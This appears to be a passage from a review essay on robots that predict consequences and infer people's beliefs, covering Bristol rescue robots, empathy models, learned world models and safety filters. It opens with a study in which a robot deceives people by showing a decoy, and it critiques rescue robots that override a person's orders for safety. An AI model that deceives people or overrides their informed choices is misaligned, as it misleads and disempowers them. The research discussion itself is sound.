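The robot found a way to carry the football openly in one hand and hide the cylinder behind its back with the other. Gray and Breazeal tested this online by having 113 people watch a video filmed from the human player's position and then choose an object, with the cylinder as the winning choice.

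| What the robot did | Chose football | Chose cylinder | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the football and hid the cylinder | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| Hid the cylinder and showed nothing | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Carried the cylinder openly | 3 | 31 | 1 |

The decoy fooled 31 of 41 people. That group then watched a second video that revealed the trick. Ten of them wanted the robot on their team in a future game before seeing this video, and 26 did afterwards.

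A program like this could distinguish between the two women near the hole. If the first woman's phone or the angle of her head kept the hole out of her view, her copy would not contain it. The engineer's copy would include the hole if she looked into it as she approached. But each copy includes only what the robot has watched that person see. If the engineer had opened the hole before the robot arrived and was now reading a drawing as she walked, the robot would treat her as unaware of it.

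In their simulation, Gray and Breazeal also assumed that every action would go as planned. They thought the method would work equally well for cooperation, but they demonstrated it with a deception. Their demonstration, like the reversed robot in the shell game, shows that a machine can use an accurate model of someone against them.

Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2025), in *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models*, took a similar approach with a simulated robot that follows a person to an unknown destination. To estimate what the person can observe, the program simulates the robot moving to the person's position and predicts what would come into view on the way. It makes these predictions with a neural network that has learned how the view changes after each move. The method assumes that the person senses and moves much as the robot does. The robot's world was a grid of 81 squares.

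### What she believes

People can believe things that are no longer true. To test whether children understand this, psychologists often use a story in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second character moves it. They then ask the child where the first character will look for it.

*MindPower* (2025) presents a similar problem for a household robot. David puts a mug on a table and leaves. Mia moves it to the dishwasher, then David returns and looks around. The program outputs three statements: David is looking for the mug, he thinks it is still on the table, and it is actually in the dishwasher. The program then plans to take the mug out and give it to him.

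Correcting every mistaken belief would soon become annoying. In *MindHelper* (2026), the robot responds to a person's false belief only when it prevents them from completing a task. For example, if David is wrong about where the apple is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only when his mistake keeps him from finding it.

This rule handles the two women better than the Bristol programs do. The woman with the phone wrongly believes the ground ahead is clear, and her mistake will stop her from getting where she is going, so the robot should act. The engineer is not mistaken about the hole, so the robot should leave her alone.

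The rule would need changes before it could be used for rescues. A failed search for an apple does no harm, but the first sign that the woman's belief was wrong might be her fall, so the robot would have to predict the failure, as the Bristol robots do, and act before it happened. *MindHelper*'s robot is also only an avatar in a simulation, so it does not have to deal with a real person's speed or unclear behaviour.

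### What she wants

The engineer wants to be in the hole. The Bristol rescue programs can represent this only through an order, and the NAO puts safety above orders. By that design, the robot should refuse if she told it to let her pass, because being in the hole counts as harm whatever her reason.

The imitation experiment suggests a better approach. If the engineer had a clear path past the hole but went to the ladder instead, a robot could infer that the hole was her goal. The woman with the phone is walking in a straight line that continues beyond the hole. A robot might use this difference to tell them apart before either spoke, although someone whose route passed close to the ladder could easily mislead it.

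Even a correct inference would not settle what the robot should do. A child might know about the hole and want to climb in to fetch a ball, but most people would stop the child. The robot would also need to judge whether the person understood the risk and was entitled to take it, which depends on facts such as the person's age and training and whether the ladder is secure.

### Asking her

Some researchers doubt that robots should rely so heavily on inferring hidden states of mind. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, points out that the child in the false-belief test watches the story without taking part. Jung argues that people mostly settle what an action means by responding to one another. Someone who raises a hand in a hallway may be greeting you, but neither of you can be sure it will count as a greeting until you respond.

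Jung expects robots built mainly on theory of mind to reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle, but does not reject theory of mind. Jung wants robots to learn how to start an interaction, keep it going and repair it when something goes wrong.

A robot following this advice might slow down and move a little toward the engineer. She could point to her ladder or tell it to go away, and the woman with the phone might look up in surprise. The robot would probably learn more from either reaction than from another ten seconds of simulation. The "danger!" exchange was a simple version of this. But an exchange takes time, so a robot that notices someone one step from the edge has to act on its best guess.

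A wheelchair-mounted robot arm at the German Aerospace Center, designed for people with severe motor impairments, can already discuss some of its mistakes with the person using it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, gave the robot a program that answers questions such as "Why can you not grasp the apple?"

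The program uses a large language model to match the question against the robot's stored information. It checks whether the robot has been taught about the object, whether the robot has detected one nearby and whether anything prevents the action. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the program changes its record.

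Unlike the robot in Winfield's storytelling proposal, this one explains stored facts rather than simulated futures, but it also lets the person correct it. The engineer could use a similar system to tell a rescue robot that she had opened the hole herself, which would make the robot more useful if she was right. When a user says that an object is missing from the robot's records, the program looks for it in the camera image first, but when a user says that a microwave is open, the program accepts this without checking. A rescue robot would need to be more careful about accepting someone's word that a hole was safe.

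### Sharing her feelings

*Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* describes affective empathy as being directly affected by another's emotional state through matching it.

Matching feelings would not help the woman with the phone. She is calm until she falls, so a robot that shared her feelings would be calm until then too. The engineer is also calm. To be alarmed for only one of them, the robot would first have to predict what was about to happen and work out what each woman knew. Affective empathy therefore cannot replace cognitive empathy in this case.

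Vanderelst and Winfield thought robots could simulate people's emotions. They cited research linking mental simulation to empathy, and suggested that, at least under time pressure, a robot might judge an action partly by the simulated feelings it led to. Their experiments scored only obedience and distance from danger. Even if they had added emotions, predicting that a fall would frighten someone would still be cognitive empathy, because the robot would not be frightened itself.

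Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, consider this gap dangerous. They argue that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on understanding feelings or acting out sympathy, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. They propose making AI "artificially vulnerable", so that it has something of its own to lose.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a member of the group, told Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI has to act as though anything good or bad that happens to other people were also happening to it. Damasio and Kingson Man had earlier outlined a machine with internal variables that represent its health. The machine would act to keep these variables in balance, and harmful actions would disturb that balance.

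Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a version of this idea in simulation. Their starting point was an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. In the simulations, one agent could get food and either eat it or pass it to a partner, who had no other source. Each agent needed to keep its energy near a set level. The agent with access to food learned by trial and error, in one of four versions:

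- **No empathy.** It tried to regulate only its own energy.
- **Cognitive empathy.** It could also observe the partner's energy, but its goal was the same.
- **Affective empathy.** The partner's need counted as part of its own, at half weight, but it could not observe the partner's energy directly.
- **Full empathy.** It had both the observation and the shared need.

Agents with no empathy or only cognitive empathy did not learn to help. In a later test, the agent had to carry the food along a row of five squares. It also had to infer the partner's energy level from an outward "expression" instead of receiving it directly. It learned to do so from how its own energy affected its expression, much as simulation theory suggests people do.

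| Version | Average time both survived (steps) |
|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 342–356 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 |
| Full empathy | 2,625–2,812 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the expression to the agent. A partner that started at the set level and never ate would last about 333 steps, because it lost 0.003 units of energy per step and the run ended when it had lost one unit. The agents with only cognitive empathy therefore gave their partners almost no help.

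### Being moved to help

Empathy also has a motivational side. *Tool or Companion?* distinguishes sharing and understanding emotions from *empathic concern*, the tendency to want to help as a result of either.

Yoshida and Man's results show that detecting a need is not enough to make an agent help if none of its goals depend on that need. As they had pointed out, an agent that regulates only its own energy always does best by eating the food itself. In the shell game, the competitive robot could predict that the proxy would lose, but its score gave it no reason to help.

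The results do not show that the missing ingredient has to be a feeling. In the simulations, "affective empathy" is an extra term in a formula, where *D* stands for an unmet need:

*D* = *D(self)* + 0.5 × *D(partner)*

The Bristol programs also include a term for harm to someone else. Their robots interrupt their own journeys to help, but Winfield says the robots have no feelings. If the extra term in Yoshida and Man's formula counts as affective empathy, the Bristol robots come close to having it too. Otherwise, Yoshida and Man's simulations show only that agents help when their goals include someone else's welfare.

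Sharing a need does not guarantee a rescue either. Suppose a robot applied the formula to the danger ratings from Winfield's example, giving the woman's danger half weight. It would pick the action with the lowest total.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and right, into the woman | 4 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The robot would stand still and let her fall. It would step in only if her danger had a weight of more than two-thirds. Winfield's rule, which involves no shared need, sends the robot to help because it puts her safety first. (The example is only illustrative, since Yoshida and Man's simulations did not use danger ratings.)

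Vulnerability would not remove the weakness that the shell game exposed either. Changing +0.5 to −0.5 in the formula would make the agent better off when its partner was hungry. Christov-Moore and colleagues may still be right that a machine with something to lose would behave better in situations its designers had not foreseen, but these simulations did not test that.

However, caring about someone without knowing her situation can lead to unneeded help. The agents with only affective empathy passed food whether or not the partner needed it, while those with full empathy were more likely to pass it when the partner's energy was low. A rescue robot that cared about the engineer but didn't understand her situation might keep pulling her away from her work.

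In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven written answers (8.3%) favored robots that understand feelings without having any. One respondent did not expect robots to feel pain but thought it would be nice if they could understand how pain shows and what it might lead to. Seven answers are weak evidence of what the public wants, but the preference is a reasonable aim for a rescue robot. The robot needs to understand why a person is in a dangerous place, but its own anxiety about the danger would not help that person.

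### Ethical without empathy?

Reilly-Cooper's limited "yes" to calling the robot ethical did not depend on empathy. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the philosopher thought any plausible moral theory must give some weight to consequences, so the robot could be described as "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". Reilly-Cooper distinguished this from the much stronger claim that it could choose the right action all things considered.

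The engineer's case illustrates the difference. The robot responds to her risk of injury but not to her expertise or her right to do her job.

Winfield's term "ethical zombie" implies more ability than the robot has. In the World Economic Forum video, he used it to mean that the robot's good behaviour comes from its programming and not from any choice. In philosophy, however, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. The rescue robot does not behave like a person when the engineer arrives, since most people would notice the ladder and let her carry on. The robot's mistake comes from missing information about her, so its lack of inner experience is not needed to explain it.

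Besides criticising the use of the word "ethical", Amanda Sharkey asks how a robot could empathise with someone's pain if it has never felt any. Drawing on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, she suggests that morality in people and other mammals develops from caring for their own bodies and extending that care to their relatives. Current robots have no living body to care for, and Sharkey sees little evidence that machines will ever have feelings. Christov-Moore and colleagues seem to accept much of this reasoning but conclude that engineers should build vulnerable machines, whereas Sharkey thinks people should keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding.

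She acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how much morality depends on empathy. Jesse Prinz, for instance, argues that people can make moral judgements without it, though he thinks they need emotions such as anger and disapproval.

Sharkey also doubts that stopping a proxy human from falling into a hole involves an ethical decision, because the robot only has to understand its physical surroundings. In her view, a robot needs moral competence only in ambiguous situations that require an understanding of people. Her distinction fits the original experiment, where every proxy was unaware of the hole and stopping it was always right. But it would be hard to keep such a robot out of ambiguous situations. Once real people are nearby, some of them will have a good reason to approach the hole, and the robot will face the kind of decision that Sharkey thinks it should not make.

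Sharkey also cites critics who object that the Bristol robots keep no record of their past decisions and cannot learn from them. A robot that blocked the engineer in the morning would block her again in the afternoon, even if she had explained why she was there. Sharkey's main concern is that calling such a machine ethical makes it easier to forget who is responsible for what it does. Here, the people responsible would be those who programmed it to treat everyone walking toward a hole as unaware of the danger, and those who put it to work on a street where engineers climb into holes.

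## Learned predictors in place of hand-built simulators, 2019–2026

The Bristol simulators contained only what somebody had programmed into them, so the engineer's ladder would not have changed their predictions.

Many researchers now let the robot learn its predictor from recordings instead of building a simulator by hand. A *learned world model* is a neural network trained to predict how a scene will change after an action. In 2019, Danijar Hafner and colleagues published a method for planning from images with such a model, and researchers have since used networks trained on huge collections of video to control real robot arms. The idea is old, and *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to Craik.

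### The same loop with a different predictor

A learned world model can do the consequence engine's job as follows:

1. An *encoder* network turns the camera image into a long list of numbers, called a *latent representation*. This replaces the positions and speeds that motion capture supplied in Bristol.
2. The program proposes some candidate actions.
3. A second network takes the latent representation and one candidate action, and predicts the latent representation that would follow. To look further ahead, the program feeds this prediction back in with another action.
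4. The program scores each predicted result.
5. The robot performs the best action, takes a new picture and starts again.

Nobody has to program a simulation of the surroundings, and the network can learn things that are very hard to code, such as how a soft bag sags when a gripper lifts it. But people still decide which actions the robot may try. They also decide what counts as harm in step 4, since nothing in a video of a woman walking into a hole marks the fall as bad.

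That second decision can be crude. *LEASH* (2026), a set of safety tests for robots, gives the same label, "HARM", whether a robot's arm bangs into the table or is on course to hit someone. It uses a single label because people judge near misses inconsistently. This is reasonable for counting failures, but a robot that scored its actions by this label alone would have no reason to hit the table rather than the person. Winfield at least ranked harms, rating a bump 4 and a fall 10.

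Designers can keep such rankings open to inspection by training a model only to predict outcomes and writing the ranking rule by hand. *Mechanical Conscience* lists a few recent designs of this type, which combine learned estimates of risk with explicit reasoning about obligations.

### Sixteen seconds to choose a movement

Assran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the network predict the latent representation of what was missing. They then trained a second network to predict the effect of moving a robot arm's gripper, using less than 62 hours of video of the arm.

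To give the robot a task, the researchers show it a photograph of the desired result. The program encodes the photograph and looks for the action whose predicted result is closest to it:

score = | predicted representation − goal representation |

The program tries 800 random movements, keeps those with the lowest scores, tries 800 more that resemble them, and so on for ten rounds. Each movement can be at most about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training videos.

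Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Each object had ten trials in each laboratory. For these tasks the researchers also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages.

Choosing one movement took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. Another system, based on the video-generating model Cosmos, took 4 minutes even though it tried only a tenth as many movements.

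In the half second the e-puck had to make 30 predictions, the Meta system could make about 250 (8,000 in 16 seconds). But each of these covers a single step, equivalent to a quarter of a second in the training videos, whereas the e-puck looked 10 seconds ahead. Looking that far would take 40 steps per action, leaving time for about six actions if the computing time grew in proportion. The predictions would also get worse, because each step builds on the errors of the last. Planning a sequence of different movements would make the computation grow rapidly, as it did in the corridor experiment.

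The need for a goal photograph is another obstacle to using this method for a rescue. A photograph can show the robot that a cup belongs on a plate, but nobody can photograph the right outcome of an emergency in advance. Assran and colleagues suggest that future work describe goals in words.

Their larger network can anticipate people's actions to some extent. Given a kitchen video that stopped one second before the cook's next action, it included the right action among its five best guesses about 40% of the time. This was a separate test, and the robot arm did not use these predictions.

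### Working out the consequences in advance

A robot can react much faster if it does most of the predicting before it starts work. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy did this with a *latent safety filter* in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). Like the NAO's ethical layer, the filter checks each action the ordinary controller proposes and can replace it.

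The researchers gave a robot arm the task of handling an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 attempts: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled sweets. They trained a world model on these recordings. They also labelled the images that showed a spill by hand and trained a small network to recognise them, so the labelled images defined what the robot treated as harm.

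The network's output, *ℓ*, is positive if an image shows no spill and negative if it does. That is not enough to prevent spills, since by the time *ℓ* turns negative the sweets are on the table. The filter therefore uses a second number, *V*, which is negative if a spill has happened or can no longer be avoided:

*V*(now) = the smaller of *ℓ*(now) and the best *V* that any action can lead to next

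A simplified example with values of 1 and −1 shows how this works:

| Situation | *ℓ* | Best *V* that can follow | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets on the table | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bag tipping too far to recover | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bag held upright by its open end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bag lying on the table | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row nothing has spilled yet, but every action leads to a spill, so *V* is already negative. If the controller selects a movement that would yank the bag up by its closed end, the filter predicts the state in the second row and blocks the movement. It would allow the arm to lift the bag by the open end.

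The robot learns *V* beforehand by practising inside the world model. While working, it only needs to predict one step ahead and look up the value of the result, which it does 15 times a second, but a new definition of harm requires new training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a possible solution, a filter that takes as input a safety rule that someone has written as a sentence.

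To test the filter, Nakamura and colleagues trained a controller to lift the bag by the wrong end. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were of a single sweet. The filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control, and with Skittles bags of other colours.

The system failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. The world model had been trained only on Skittles, and the researchers suspected that it could not predict how a different bag would move. This is a new version of the reality gap. An engineer can look up and correct the size of a simulated hole in a hand-built simulator, but finding out what a network has failed to learn about bags is much harder.

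Newer work tries to make the filters more cautious when their predictions are poor. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that over-optimistic predictions about unfamiliar situations can make a filter miss even the types of failure that were in its training data. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the robot compares each prediction with what its sensors detect next, and allows for a wider range of bad outcomes when its recent predictions have been wrong. The e-puck discarded its old predictions, so it could not adjust in this way.

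*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. Making the filter more cautious cannot restore information that the encoder has discarded. If the woman with the phone and the engineer had the same latent representation, no scoring rule could tell them apart.

In principle, a filter like this could rescue someone. If researchers labelled images of people lying in holes as failures, *V* would drop as the woman approached the hole and the robot kept to its own route. The filter would then take over while some action could still save her. But the world model would need recordings of people falling into holes, and of robots stopping them, which would be hard to collect safely. The Skittles filter also waits until the last moment to act, which leaves little room for error when a person may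 not respond as predicted.

In published tests, real robots are far from predicting how their actions will affect people. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), for example, a walking humanoid uses a latent safety filter to avoid a blue bin.

### Rehearsing accidents on video

Google DeepMind has used a learned model to look for harmful behaviour in a robot before it operates around people. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), its robotics team adapted Veo, which generates video from text. The adapted version takes a picture of a scene and a planned series of robot poses, and generates video of the predicted outcome from four camera angles.

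The team compared the generated videos, each 8 seconds long, with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The videos correctly showed which of eight versions of the robot's control program were better, but the robots succeeded less often in the videos than in the real trials.

The researchers then used an image editor to add hazards to the starting pictures. In one scene, a person's hand was close to a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. In another video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

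This is a good use of prediction, because testing for such behaviour with a real hand would risk injury. However, Veo only predicted the contact, and people judged the results from the videos. The videos also contained mistakes, including an object that appeared out of nowhere.

The robot does not use Veo while operating. In this respect, the method resembles the desktop simulators that roboticists used before the Bristol experiments, though Veo's images are much more realistic.

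### Predicting how people react to the robot

*NavThinker* (2026) describes a world model that predicts how a scene and the pedestrians in it will change under different robot actions. The researchers trained a robot in simulated buildings and rewarded it partly based on the predicted paths of the people around it. The robot also receives the predictions as input when it chooses its next move. The researchers later ran the system on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

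The system can therefore represent that a person may walk differently because of what the robot does, which a simple ballistic model leaves out. It uses these predictions to reach its destination without disturbing people. A robot attempting a rescue would instead need them to find the action that changes somebody's path the most.

*PeRoI* (2025) provides some data on how people change their paths around robots. It contains recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, with a stationary robot and with a moving one. People kept away from moving robots more than from stationary ones, and their reactions depended on the type of robot. Some ignored the robots or were drawn to them.

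This partly supports the assumption behind the e-puck rescue that people will turn away from an approaching robot, though real pedestrians do so less reliably than the proxy human did.

### Judging danger in words

Some robots now use general AI models that take in text and images and produce text. These models can draw on a great deal of information about ladders, children and medicines that the Bristol simulators lacked.

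Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested such models with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based partly on injury reports from American hospitals. In one case, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury from a list and rates its severity. It then predicts whether telling the grandmother would remove the risk, reduce it, increase it or make no difference.

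This question is closer to Winfield's example than a test with a bag of sweets is, because the robot did not cause the danger. The three largest models tested, all from 2025, on average identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written cases. They were worse at judging actions. The best scores were 74% for whether an action was safe and 66% for how severe the remaining risk would be.

The researchers also generated 287 short videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos, and its average error was under 0.75 seconds. A person walking at a normal pace covers about a metre in 0.75 seconds, which could be the distance between the woman and the hole. Gemini also answered in hindsight, whereas a robot has to decide before the accident happens.

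These models mostly classify situations rather than simulate them. The questions in the first version of the benchmark, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), covered only whether an instruction was desirable in a given context. The newer questions about actions require a kind of prediction, but the answer is a label such as "reduces risk". The label includes no positions or times, so it cannot show whether the robot would reach the grandmother before the child swallowed the pill.

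Engineers combine these judgements with other safety systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes reasoning about safety in words alongside a separate low-level system for avoiding collisions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that a later version can detect people nearby and stop the robot if someone gets too close. Stopping protects people from the robot, but it would not help the woman in Winfield's example, who falls if the robot stands still.

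In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone, which would rule out rescues.

### No rescue experiment yet

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a robot with a learned world model rescues a person, or even a proxy human, from a danger the robot did not cause. Winfield's 2025 remark that no real-world ethical robots existed still seems true of rescue robots.

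The closest work concerns robots that offer help without being asked. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAgent, a system that watches a scene and repeatedly chooses whether to respond or stay silent. If it chooses to respond, a second model selects what to say or do.

The researchers trained the first model on 20,258 internet videos. An automated process used each complete video to mark when a response would have been useful, but the model received only the footage up to each decision. This avoids the hindsight problem in the ASIMOV videos.

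The researchers then tested ProAgent on Reachy Mini, a small robot. In 20 cases that called for a warning, ProAgent's timing was off by 1.26 seconds on average, and it scored 0.893 out of 1 for completing the right response. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, was off by 4.08 seconds and scored 0.712. In a separate recording, a person slumps back onto a sofa, and a robot approaches and stays nearby.

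ProAgent tries to prevent harm that it did not cause, but it does not simulate the results of its possible actions. It can learn that people walking toward hazards need a warning, but it cannot compare calling out with stepping in front of someone. Yang and colleagues caution that a timely response to a recorded video does not show that anyone would benefit, and that detecting a need does not give a robot permission to act.

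| Work | Does it predict what happens to a bystander? | Does it act against harm it did not cause? | Was it tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues | Not when planning | No | No, only with objects on a table |
| Nakamura and colleagues | No | No | A person steered the arm, but the hazard was spilled sweets |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Yes, including contact with a hand | No, it tests robots in advance | No, the team used props |
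| *NavThinker* | Yes, it predicts pedestrians' paths | No, it tries not to disturb them | Mainly with simulated pedestrians |
| Jindal and colleagues | Only in words | No, the models answer questions | No, they used written cases and generated videos |
| Yang and colleagues | It detects a need but does not simulate outcomes | Yes, by warning or approaching | Yes, people appear in the robot recordings |

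Many safety tests leave out rescues by design. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests whether a robot refuses instructions that would cause harm in 91 hazardous household scenes. The researchers removed hazards that the robot could not cause, such as a collapsing structure. A robot could therefore get a perfect score and still fail to stop someone from walking into a hole.

*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) does include dangers to other people. In its example, the robot should notice that someone might fall and alert the caregiver without waiting for a request. The published picture shows an illustrative warning that no robot actually gave. The robot should also stop offering help when a person declines it. That would suit the engineer, but a person may refuse help without understanding the risk, which is the same weakness as in the Bristol "danger!" exchange.

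Testing a physical rescue would be harder, because a failure could hurt someone. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends starting in simulation, then using harmless substitutes, with someone independent ready to intervene. It also warns against treating measurements such as force or displacement as direct evidence about human injury. The Bristol group's proxy humans were harmless substitutes, and a learned world model could be tested with them too. The model would have to learn from camera images how a proxy moves and reacts to the robot, whereas the Bristol programmers had supplied that information.
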